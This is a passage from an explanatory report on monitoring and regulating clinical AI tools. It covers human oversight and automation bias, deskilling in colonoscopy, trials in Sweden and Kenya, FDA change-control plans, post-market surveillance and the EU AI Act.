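Monitoring is even harder when several organisations each see only part of the system. For example, the letter tool's maker might build it on a general-purpose model from an AI laboratory.

| Who | What they can see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| The AI laboratory | Changes to the model, and requests to it if the contract allows | What the hospital does with the answers |
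| The tool's maker | Its own software's logs, and complaints from all its customers | Some changes to the model, and what happens to patients |
| The hospital | Letters, staff and patients | Changes to the model, and other hospitals' problems |
| The patient | How long the appointment took to arrive | Whether a tool had any part in the delay |

If the laboratory updates the model and the tool starts missing more letters, the hospital sees the misses but doesn't know that the update caused them, while the laboratory knows about the update but doesn't see its effect. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents widen these gaps in information, because responsibility is spread over many companies and the EU's rules rely on each of them disclosing what it knows. Staff can widen them further by using AI tools through personal accounts that their employer doesn't know about.

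Sharing information would help people find faults sooner. If the fault affected ten similar hospitals, and each audited 10% of its unflagged letters on the day they arrived, their pooled results would reveal it in about four days instead of 40. But the records may contain personal data that a hospital can't legally share without consent, and an AI company may have promised its business customers not to share their data. Companies also have little reason to publicise their incidents. In *Position*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop want governments to collect and connect data on where models are in use, how people use them and what harm follows.

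When a model's weights can be downloaded, there may be no central records of its use. A hospital that runs such a model on its own computers can monitor it closely, but the developer learns only what users choose to report.

### Who acts on an alarm

One of NIST's workshop participants asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" At the Mayo Clinic, the team that noticed the missing scans could change the rules for sending them to the algorithm. El Arab and colleagues found that monitoring of clinical AI was more useful when linked to a way of correcting faults. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* reports that many institutions have no lasting arrangements for monitoring, and recommends assigning responsibility for it and setting "stop rules" in advance.

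A monitoring system can detect a possible threat and still leave staff unsure how to respond. In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged a ChatGPT user's descriptions of gun violence and passed them to staff. About a dozen employees discussed whether to tell the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Managers decided that the messages did not meet the company's threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm, and OpenAI closed the account without telling the police. According to eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account*, the user later opened a second account, which the company discovered only after the police had named the user as the suspect in a shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The attack, in February 2026, killed eight people and injured 27.

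That decision was harder than it looks in hindsight, because very few people who write about violence go on to commit it, and a lower threshold would send the police many harmless people's private conversations. OpenAI had someone responsible for the alarm and a rule for acting on it, so the dispute is about whether the rule was right. Later that month the company said that under its revised rules it would have referred the case to the police (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026)).

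The letter tool's owner needs a simpler rule. When the chart crosses its limit, a named manager should be able to put clerks back on the unflagged letters that day, before anyone knows the cause. If the decision has to wait for a committee that meets once a month, the delay will average 15 days, and the tool will miss another 30 urgent letters in that time.

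## Can human supervision catch the errors?

Putting clerks back on the unflagged letters helps patients only if the clerks recognise the urgent ones. Most rules for AI also depend on people recognising its errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls human oversight "the safeguard every regime relies on", and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems.

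Supervision can also add errors. At the hospital where 2% of letters are urgent, the tool flags 18 of the day's 20 urgent letters. Suppose staff find one of the two it missed but dismiss one of the 18 correct flags as a false alarm. The hospital then acts on 18 urgent letters, as many as if staff had accepted every flag.

If the tool catches a share s of urgent letters, and staff rescue a share c of those it misses but wrongly dismiss a share w of those it flags, the hospital catches this share overall:

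s(1 − w) + (1 − s)c

When s is 90%, supervision helps only if c is more than nine times w. When s is 99%, c has to be more than 99 times w, so staff have to be more selective about overruling a better tool.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out three increasingly demanding goals for supervision. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person spots bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person overrides the system only when it is wrong, and the two together do better than either would alone. The staff in the example detect some errors but do not achieve synergy.

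### Why people miss a machine's mistakes

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer instead of looking for the evidence oneself, affects experts too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. Expecting help from an AI may be enough to make doctors perform worse. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a mammography study in which doctors detected less when they expected AI support.

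Some people already trust these systems too little, so telling staff to be more sceptical is not an easy solution. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that people with too much confidence in their own judgement override correct outputs.

False alarms cause a different problem, alarm fatigue, in which people learn from experience to ignore an alarm that is usually false. A nurse who ignored every alert from Epic's sepsis score would have been right seven times out of eight.

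Supervisors often lack time as well. If one clerk at the hospital had to read all 933 unflagged letters in an eight-hour day, the clerk would have about 31 seconds for each. Some supervisors also lack the information to judge. A clerk can read the letter, but a bank employee who sees only a credit score has nothing to check it against.

The work is also dull, since a clerk reads more than 450 unflagged letters for each urgent one. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person's mind will wander. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of oversight in everyday work, treats a badly designed job as a way for oversight to fail as well as a burden on the person doing it.

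### When the public has to judge the advice

The person who decides whether to trust an AI's answer may have no training. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of this situation, run at the University of Oxford. The trial gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache. Each person had to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, often an internet search.

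When researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

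The transcripts show where the models' knowledge failed to reach people's answers. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of the conversations, well below 95%, partly because people left out symptoms. Of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, 16 began with incomplete information. When a conversation did mention a relevant condition, at most about half of the people put one in their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions people finally listed, 39% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

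The models also made errors. Two people described symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but a model's response to one recommended emergency care, while its response to the other recommended lying down in a dark room.

Ordinary testing would not have predicted any of this. When the team replaced the participants with simulated patients played by another language model, these named a relevant condition 61% of the time. How well they did on a given scenario was also unrelated to how well real people did on it.

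Bean and colleagues collected their data in autumn 2024, and today's models are far more capable. A model that asked better questions would probably draw out some of the symptoms that participants left out. It is unclear whether people would then choose better among its suggestions. The participants were also healthy people reading about an illness, and the fear or pain of real patients might change how they listen.

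### Losing the skill to check

Supervisors need to be able to do the task themselves, and they may get worse at it if a machine usually does it for them. Budzyń and colleagues looked for this decline in colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen. They then used it on some days and not on others, so the researchers could see how doctors performed without it.

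Before they started using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one adenoma in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did with the AI switched off, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

This observational study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so other changes at the same time could explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures nearly doubled. Busier doctors might look less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. The fall was also largest at the centres with the highest rates beforehand, as would be expected if those rates were partly due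 to luck.

With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of cases, also below the earlier 28.4%, though that difference could be chance. This is another reason for caution, because a change in patients or workload would explain both falls, while a loss of unaided skill would explain only the fall without AI. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change.

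Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), saw several reasons not to conclude that AI alone was responsible. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study "a reassuring signal". Loss of skill is therefore a plausible danger that nobody has yet measured well. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work for periods with and without AI.

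If the effect is real, it also weakens some of the evidence in favour of AI. Trials of AI in colonoscopy usually compare doctors with and without it. If the doctors have grown used to the AI, their unaided results will be unusually poor and the AI will look better than it is.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green (2021) argues that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms can do harm. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world, many of which call for a person to review or make the final decision. But the evidence suggests that people are poor at this kind of supervision. Requiring it anyway makes a flawed system look safe enough to use, and lets vendors and agencies shirk responsibility when the system does harm.

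This could easily happen at the hospital. Suppose it cuts the clerks to one, and a patient comes to harm because the tool missed a letter and the clerk skimmed it in 31 seconds. The hospital can truthfully report that a staff member read the letter, and the clerk takes the blame for a failure that the company and the managers made almost inevitable. According to the Ford School (2025), Green similarly noted in the Financial Times that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

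Instead, Green would make agencies justify a system before they adopt it. An agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence is mixed but reply that oversight can be effective under certain conditions. The supervisor needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, enough self-control to stay attentive and act, and the intention to reduce the risk. A supervisor whose stop button doesn't work, for example, lacks the power to change the outcome. Gaube and colleagues add that one person watching individual outputs is rarely enough. Others have to look at patterns over weeks and change the system, and someone has to enforce the rules.

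Both sides want oversight that demonstrably reduces harm, but they differ on what to do when the evidence is missing. Green would keep the system out of use, whereas a rule that only requires a human reviewer would allow it. Green seems right, because supervision can be tested before anyone relies on it, as trials in Sweden and Kenya have done.

### Breast screening in Sweden

In traditional breast screening, two radiologists read every scan. According to Lund University, the AI system in Sweden's MASAI trial gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

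The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or the traditional one. According to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), earlier analyses found that radiologists' reading work fell by 44% and cancer detections rose by 29%. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a clear scan, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026).

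HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. Traditional screening caught 73.8% of cancers, and AI-supported screening caught more. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, according to epocrates, so the extra detections did not come from recalling more healthy women.

ecancer reports the main result as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses, which claims too much. The two rates amount to about 82 and 93 women, and a gap of 11 could easily be chance. Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to test whether AI-supported screening was no worse than the traditional kind by more than a set margin, and it passed. Matching two readers with 44% less work is a very good result anyway, especially where radiologists are scarce.

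The trial tested the whole arrangement, so its results don't show how often radiologists caught the AI's mistakes. But the arrangement avoided several of the usual problems. The radiologists could judge the image itself, they were doing their normal job rather than watching a machine do it, and the scans most likely to contain a cancer got the most attention.

### A safety net in Nairobi

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, reversed the usual roles by having an AI check the clinician's work. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to review the notes as the clinician writes them. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice the clinician can open or ignore, and red for a serious concern. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can keep the original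 decision.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where Penda had randomly given half the clinicians the tool. Independent doctors rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

The tool had much less effect in its first month, which Penda treated as a settling-in period. Clinicians with the tool left about as many serious problems uncorrected as those without it. (The tool also ran for the second group but hid its alerts, so Penda could count them.) Penda found that most of the red alerts were good but that clinicians often didn't act on them.

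In response, respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached others. Penda also told clinicians how their response to red alerts compared with their peers', and many were surprised. It asked them to write their notes during the visit, because some had been writing them after the patient had collected the medicine. After this, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% with the tool and stayed at 40% without it.

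| Reduction in errors | First month | After active training |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% |
| Ordering tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

Training may not explain all of the improvement. During the first month, Penda also adjusted the alerts and sped up the software, which had become too slow to be useful when many clinicians used it at once. The estimates are uncertain enough that some of the improvement could be due to chance. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and helped analyse it. Two doctors rating the same visit also often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

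*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reports a follow-up randomised trial of whether patients did better when their clinician had the tool, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool, with an odds ratio of 0.77, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the tool may have made no difference. Expert reviewers found better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans in the group with the tool.

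The trial was too small to settle the question because few patients in either group had bad outcomes. Detecting a modest effect on rare events such as deaths would require more than 100,000 patients. The trial also began four days after the earlier study ended, in largely the same clinics, so some clinicians in the control group had probably just spent weeks learning from the tool. This may have reduced the difference between the two groups.

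An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the panel considered their response justified in 28.4%. This time, clinicians had no added incentives to use the tool. Agweyu and colleagues defend this as closer to normal practice, but it may also explain why clinicians often didn't fully follow good advice. Forcing them to follow every alert would have been dangerous too, because the panel judged 4% of the alerts unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

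### What makes supervision work

The supervisor needs information that does not come from the machine. At Penda, clinicians record a diagnosis before the tool comments on it, so they have their own view to compare with the alert. The hospital could likewise have clerks judge a letter before they see whether the tool flagged it. This takes time, so the hospital might do it only for a sample of letters, or only for those with scores close to the threshold.

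Alerts have to be few enough for people to attend to them. In Penda's early tests, the tool raised a red alert whenever details were missing from a patient's history. The alerts were reasonable, but clinicians could not have resolved them all without changing how they worked, so Penda relaxed the rule. Another approach is to involve a person only when the system is uncertain. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which a model produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the system goes ahead with it, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. On some tasks, people chose more accurately from the shortened list than from all the options.

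Whether people can use their authority to overrule the system depends partly on timing. Penda first considered running its check when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Moving the check earlier made it easier for clinicians to use the authority they already had. A hospital clerk who has to persuade a busy consultant before marking a letter as urgent has little authority in practice.

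Human supervision is harder with AI agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that the usual oversight methods were designed for a system that gives a person one output to judge. An agent may take hundreds of actions in an hour. If it asks permission for each, the person will soon approve them without reading them. If it asks only about unusual actions, someone has to find a signal that separates the bad ones from the merely unusual.

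Finally, the hospital should measure how many errors its supervisors catch. It could slip copies of old urgent letters, with invented names, into the unflagged pile and count how many the clerks pick out. Adding one a day for 100 days would give a catch rate accurate to within about 10 percentage points. Staff should know about the test, and somebody has to remove the copies before they use up real appointments.

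If the clerks find 20 of the 100 urgent letters the tool missed, the hospital's overall catch rate rises from 90% to only 92%. The safety case's claim that staff would read every urgent letter within two working days would still be true. But each week, clerks would read about eight urgent letters and return them to the pile without recognising them as urgent.

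## How can regulators approve a product that keeps changing?

Suppose the maker of the letter tool wants to sell it in the United States, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices there, treats the tool as a device. The FDA reviews version 1.0 and lets it onto the market. A year later, the company has retrained the model twice, the hospital has replaced its scanners, and the clerks have stopped reading most of the unflagged letters. The FDA has reviewed none of this, and its approval still rests on tests of version 1.0. (Strictly, the FDA "clears" most AI devices and "approves" only the riskiest, but "approval" here covers both.)

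Sandalow, Adams and Loud explain in *FDA Oversight* (2025) that the FDA built its rules for devices that stay the same. A hip implant, the example in ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm*, does not change after approval. Reviewing each new version of software as if it were a new implant would be slow. The FDA aims to finish its most common kind of review in 90 days, not counting time waiting for the company's answers. A company that retrained its model every three months would have each new version ready at about the time the FDA approved the previous one.

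Forbidding changes to the tool would not keep its performance the same. Healthcare IT News' *HHS to fund AI-enabled medical device maintenance tools* notes that a device can get worse as its surroundings change.

Under adaptive regulation, the regulator plans from the start to revise its rules as evidence comes in. It can approve some future changes in advance, grant permission that lapses unless the company produces more evidence, or supervise a limited trial before deciding. It can also require monitoring and set a date for reviewing the rule itself. These methods work only if somebody collects the evidence and the regulator is willing to act on it.

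### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, a company normally needs a new clearance to change a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, or to make a major change to its intended use. The exception is a change listed in a predetermined change control plan. The FDA approves this plan along with the device, and the company can then make the listed changes without a new clearance.

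Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first plans to 2020, several years before Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve them. One early plan covered Caption Guidance, software that helps a user take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA published its final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024.

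A plan has three parts. For the letter tool, they might look like this:

| Part | What the company has to set out | Letter tool |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes it intends to make | Retrain the model on scanned handwritten letters, up to four times a year |
| Modification protocol | The data, retraining method, tests, pass marks and release procedure for each change | Test on 1,550 urgent letters that the model has never seen; show with 95% confidence that it catches more than 88%; set a separate pass mark for handwriting; tell hospitals before each update |
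| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together | The tool should miss fewer handwritten letters but may flag more ordinary ones, so wrong flags must stay below 6% |

The plan would not cover a version that books appointments by itself, because that is a new function. It also would not allow the company to lower the 88% pass mark, or to start sorting children's letters if the FDA had reviewed the tool only for adults. Each of these changes would need a new review. The company could not release a retrained version that failed its test.

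The FDA has been cautious about software that learns continuously from the cases it processes. According to the Norwegian Directorate of Health, the agency had not approved any such device by November 2024. A company instead produces a series of fixed versions and tests each one before release.

Those tests can require a lot of data. If a new version really catches 90% of urgent letters, the company needs to test it on about 1,550 of them to have an 80% chance of showing that the rate is above 88%. A hospital that receives 20 urgent letters a day would take 11 weeks to supply that many, so the company would have to collect letters from several hospitals.

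The wording of the pass mark also needs care. Suppose the plan allowed any version whose catch rate was no more than one percentage point below that of the version before it. After ten updates, the rate could fall from 90% to 80%, doubling the number of missed letters, even though every update passed its test. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021), in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device*, call this gradual decline "bio-creep" and found that some reasonable-looking approval policies allow it. Comparing each version with the original reduces the problem, though a company that tests often enough will eventually pass a worse version by luck. US law also stops the decline from spreading to other products, because a company that seeks clearance by comparing its device with an existing one has to use the version the FDA reviewed, not a later one changed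 under a plan.

Plans are probably still uncommon, because about two-thirds of AI devices were authorised before companies had much chance to use the final guidance. AdvaMed's *AI Policy Roadmap* (2025), from the device industry's main American lobby group, counted over 1,000 authorised AI devices in March 2025, three months after the guidance came out. MedTech Dive reported a total of over 1,500 by September 2026.

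### What recalls and adverse-event reports show

Approving changes in advance is safer if somebody notices when a change goes wrong. In the United States, the FDA relies heavily on reports of harm and malfunction, most of which come from manufacturers.

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined these reports for 823 AI devices and found only 943 up to the end of 2023. A few products accounted for nearly all of them. The other devices may hardly ever have failed, but the reports would look much the same if they had failed without anyone noticing. A report requires an event, such as a crash or an injury, that somebody connects with the device. If the letter tool's catch rate fell from 90% to 80%, two more appointments a day would be late, but there would be no such event to report.

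*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) linked 182 recalls to 60 of the 950 AI devices the FDA had authorised by November 2024. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled devices had not gone through a clinical trial.

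The figure of 60 is a poor measure of how many devices are unsafe, because a recall may mean only a software update, and a company that looks hard for faults will recall more often than a careless one. The timing of the recalls is more useful, because faults that appear within a year were often there at the start. This suggests that the first review misses many faults, regardless of how the product later changes.

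Hospital staff also see problems. AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care* describes a survey of 124 people responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. Nearly a third had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% reported an error that had reached or affected a patient. That is only about 11 people, and the survey covers only what they knew about, but it suggests that these errors are not extremely rare.

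### Generative AI and the FDA's two axes

A tool that writes text is harder to test than one that returns a score. By September 2026, the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI, although MedTech Dive reports that the agency had given a few such devices "breakthrough" status, including software that drafts radiology reports.

In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions, to get advice on how to regulate such devices. The paper has no legal force, and the FDA leaves open whether the ideas in it would require new powers.

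The FDA proposes to place each function of a device on two axes. One is what the software does, and the other is how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four levels of activity. If the company rebuilt the letter tool on a language model, it could offer a version at each level:

| Level of activity | What the letter tool would do |
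|---|---|
| Non-directive | List the symptoms that the family doctor mentions |
| Action-directing | Flag the letter as urgent |
| Action-taking with a clinician's supervision | Book an early appointment, which a nurse has to confirm |
| Fully autonomous | Book the appointment with nobody checking |

The consequences of a mistake depend on what the letter is about. A mistake about a sore knee might mean a few more weeks of discomfort, while one about a suspected cancer could be fatal. The FDA would ask for more evidence as a device moved up either axis, but Covington notes that the agency doesn't specify how much, or how the scheme fits with its three existing risk classes for devices.

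The FDA bases its proposed testing on the way doctors qualify. Doctors can't be examined on every possible patient, and *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency as writing that for generative devices "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for the usual testing. A device would first take standard tests of knowledge and safe behaviour. The company would then confirm the results in conditions closer to clinical use, for instance in shadow mode or with actors playing patients. It would have to test the finished product, not just the language model inside it.

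The remaining problem is updates to a language model that belongs to another company. The FDA asks whether contracts and technical controls could deal with this. For example, the device maker could require notice of any update, stay on one version of the model for as long as possible, and run the same few hundred letters through the tool every morning to check whether the answers change. The FDA also suggests that AI laboratories could voluntarily give it confidential files about their models, which device makers could then cite without seeing the contents.

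The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Testing the letter tool on 150 urgent letters instead of 1,550 would leave its catch rate uncertain by about five percentage points either way instead of one and a half. The company would save months, but hospitals would learn the catch rate more precisely only by using the tool. Lenz observes that the FDA has offered a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

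### What companies and hospitals asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments, and their advice differed widely, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because two companies could describe similar devices differently. That complaint seems fair. If the letter tool listed the most alarming letters first without flagging any, it would be hard to say whether it was directing anyone to act.

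The Chamber also warns against sharp boundaries, where a small difference in how a product is described brings much heavier requirements, because companies would design their products to fall just below the line. It wants the FDA to count both needlessly sending people to hospital and failing to send those who need to go as mistakes, and to test devices on defined tasks instead of for general "competency".

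It also asks for the risk rating to take account of any qualified person who reviews the output before someone acts on it. This request is more doubtful, because clinicians in Nairobi fully followed fewer than one in five of the AI's red alerts, though an expert panel thought nearly all of them were sound. Having a reviewer should lower the rating only if the company can show that reviewers catch the errors.

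Doctors and hospitals want makers to take more of the responsibility. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups consider technology companies best equipped to evaluate their own tools. The American Hospital Association (2025) had already asked for monitoring standards for vendors, arguing that existing device rules do not fully account for problems such as bias, invented answers and declining performance.

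AdvaMed disagrees. According to MedTech Dive, it told the FDA that existing quality rules already contain "robust mechanisms" for monitoring devices after sale, and that duplicate requirements could harm both safety and innovation. The 943 reports make the claim of robustness hard to accept, because the existing mechanisms seem to produce almost no information about most of the devices they cover.

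Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working, but said "that's not always happening".

### A national surveillance system

On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026), a non-profit organisation that works on patient safety, announced that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, had described the work at a conference two weeks earlier but did not give the contract's value or name any hospitals. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for American hospitals to help build a method for measuring how devices perform over time where clinicians use them.

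*FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) adds that ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse 12 months of data and publish the results on public dashboards. On that schedule, the first full results are unlikely before 2028.

ECRI also now accepts reports of errors by AI tools through its existing network for reporting device problems. The two projects should find different problems, because a clinician can report a bizarre answer the same day, while a slow decline in performance shows up only in measurements.

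The hospitals that volunteer will probably be those that already monitor their tools well. If so, the dashboards will show how devices perform under good supervision and miss the places where they perform worst. The contract also gives nobody new powers. Schabacker asked hospitals to decide in advance who has the authority to take a device out of use. The FDA will face a similar question when a dashboard shows a device failing in one hospital and working in nine others.

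### Europe's high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act deals with change in a similar way but covers many more products. It treats two groups of systems as "high-risk". The first is AI in products that already need an outside safety check, which include many medical devices and would probably include the letter tool. The second is AI for sensitive purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring and deciding which emergency patients to treat first.

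Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. For most systems in the sensitive-purpose group, the provider does this itself. For a medical device, the outside body that inspects the device under existing law also checks the AI requirements.

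Under the EU AI Act, a provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change after sale that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider specified in advance in its technical documents. This resembles the FDA's change control plan, except that no outsider approves the list of changes when providers assess themselves.

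A hospital can also take on a provider's duties without meaning to. Under Article 25, this happens if the hospital substantially modifies a high-risk system or uses a general-purpose chatbot for a high-risk purpose, such as sorting emergency patients.

Article 72 requires providers to monitor a system after sale under a written plan. They must collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life to check that it still complies with the Act. (Separate rules cover the reporting of serious incidents.) For the letter tool, the plan might require each hospital to read a random tenth of its unflagged letters and tell the company how many were urgent. The company is responsible for the monitoring but the letters belong to the hospital, so the plan will work only if their contract covers who reads the letters and who pays.

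These rules do not apply yet, so nobody knows how well they work. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for AI used for sensitive purposes and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. Amendments in 2026 moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. The amendments did not change the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. The Commission has also proposed regulating AI in medical devices mainly through device law, so the rules for the letter tool may change again before they take effect.

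### Sandboxes and the AI Airlock

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision before full approval. The AI Act requires every member state to have one, though the 2026 amendments extended the deadline. A company that follows the regulator's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act for breaches during the trial, but it still has to compensate anyone it harms.

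Britain started earlier, in 2024, when its medicines regulator, the MHRA, opened a sandbox for medical AI called the AI Airlock. It chose five technologies for the pilot, including software that drafts the summary of a radiology report, a tool that answers clinicians' questions from medical guidelines, and a service that monitors other AI tools in hospitals. The MHRA used them to work through problems that its rules handle poorly, such as invented answers, outputs that clinicians can't interpret, and declining performance after installation. A second round followed with new products.

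The pilot gave the regulator and the companies lessons about what evidence to collect. Taking part did not bring approval. With five products and no comparison group, the pilot could not show whether a sandbox gets safe tools to patients sooner. In October 2026, British and American regulators were still discussing frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

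The best measurements of regulatory sandboxes come from finance, where Britain has run one since 2016. *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering it. Investors evidently value a regulator's attention, but the amount of capital raised doesn't measure whether customers were safer.

Other trials give companies more freedom. An FDA pilot called TEMPO lets some digital health companies collect data from real patients without first getting approval. One of them, Limbic, uses an AI voice to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone. Yesil reports that draft guidance in Britain would limit five AI tools for prostate scans to a two-year trial instead of full adoption. A time limit makes it easier to stop using a disappointing tool, because the hospital has to justify continuing.

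### Is advance approval too lax?

Under a change control plan, the company tests the new version, evaluates the results and releases it. The FDA approves the method in advance but does not see the results before release. Few faults reach the FDA through adverse-event reports, so a bad update could stay in use for a long time.

The recall figures do not establish whether this happens. Most of the devices they cover probably had no change plan, and the early recalls suggest that the FDA's full review missed faults. The figures support stronger testing and monitoring of every device more than they count against change plans. Keeping a product unchanged also has dangers. A rule that slowed corrections would have kept the older version of Epic's sepsis score in use for longer.

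How lax a plan is depends largely on how quickly someone would notice a bad update. Suppose a new version of the letter tool is meant to raise the catch rate from 90% to 95%, so that the hospital catches one more urgent letter a day. Sometimes an update goes wrong and lowers the rate to 80%, so the hospital misses two more a day. A 90-day review that stopped every bad update would also delay each good one, and the hospital would miss 90 urgent letters that the new version would have caught. Releasing every update immediately would avoid that delay, but each bad one would do harm until staff noticed and withdrew it.

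| How the hospital watches the tool | Time a bad update stays in use | Extra misses | Immediate release is better if bad updates are fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes for all patients | 34 days | 68 | 57% |
| Only the number of flags | About 100 days | About 200 | 31% |
| Not at all, until a yearly check | 365 days | 730 | 11% |

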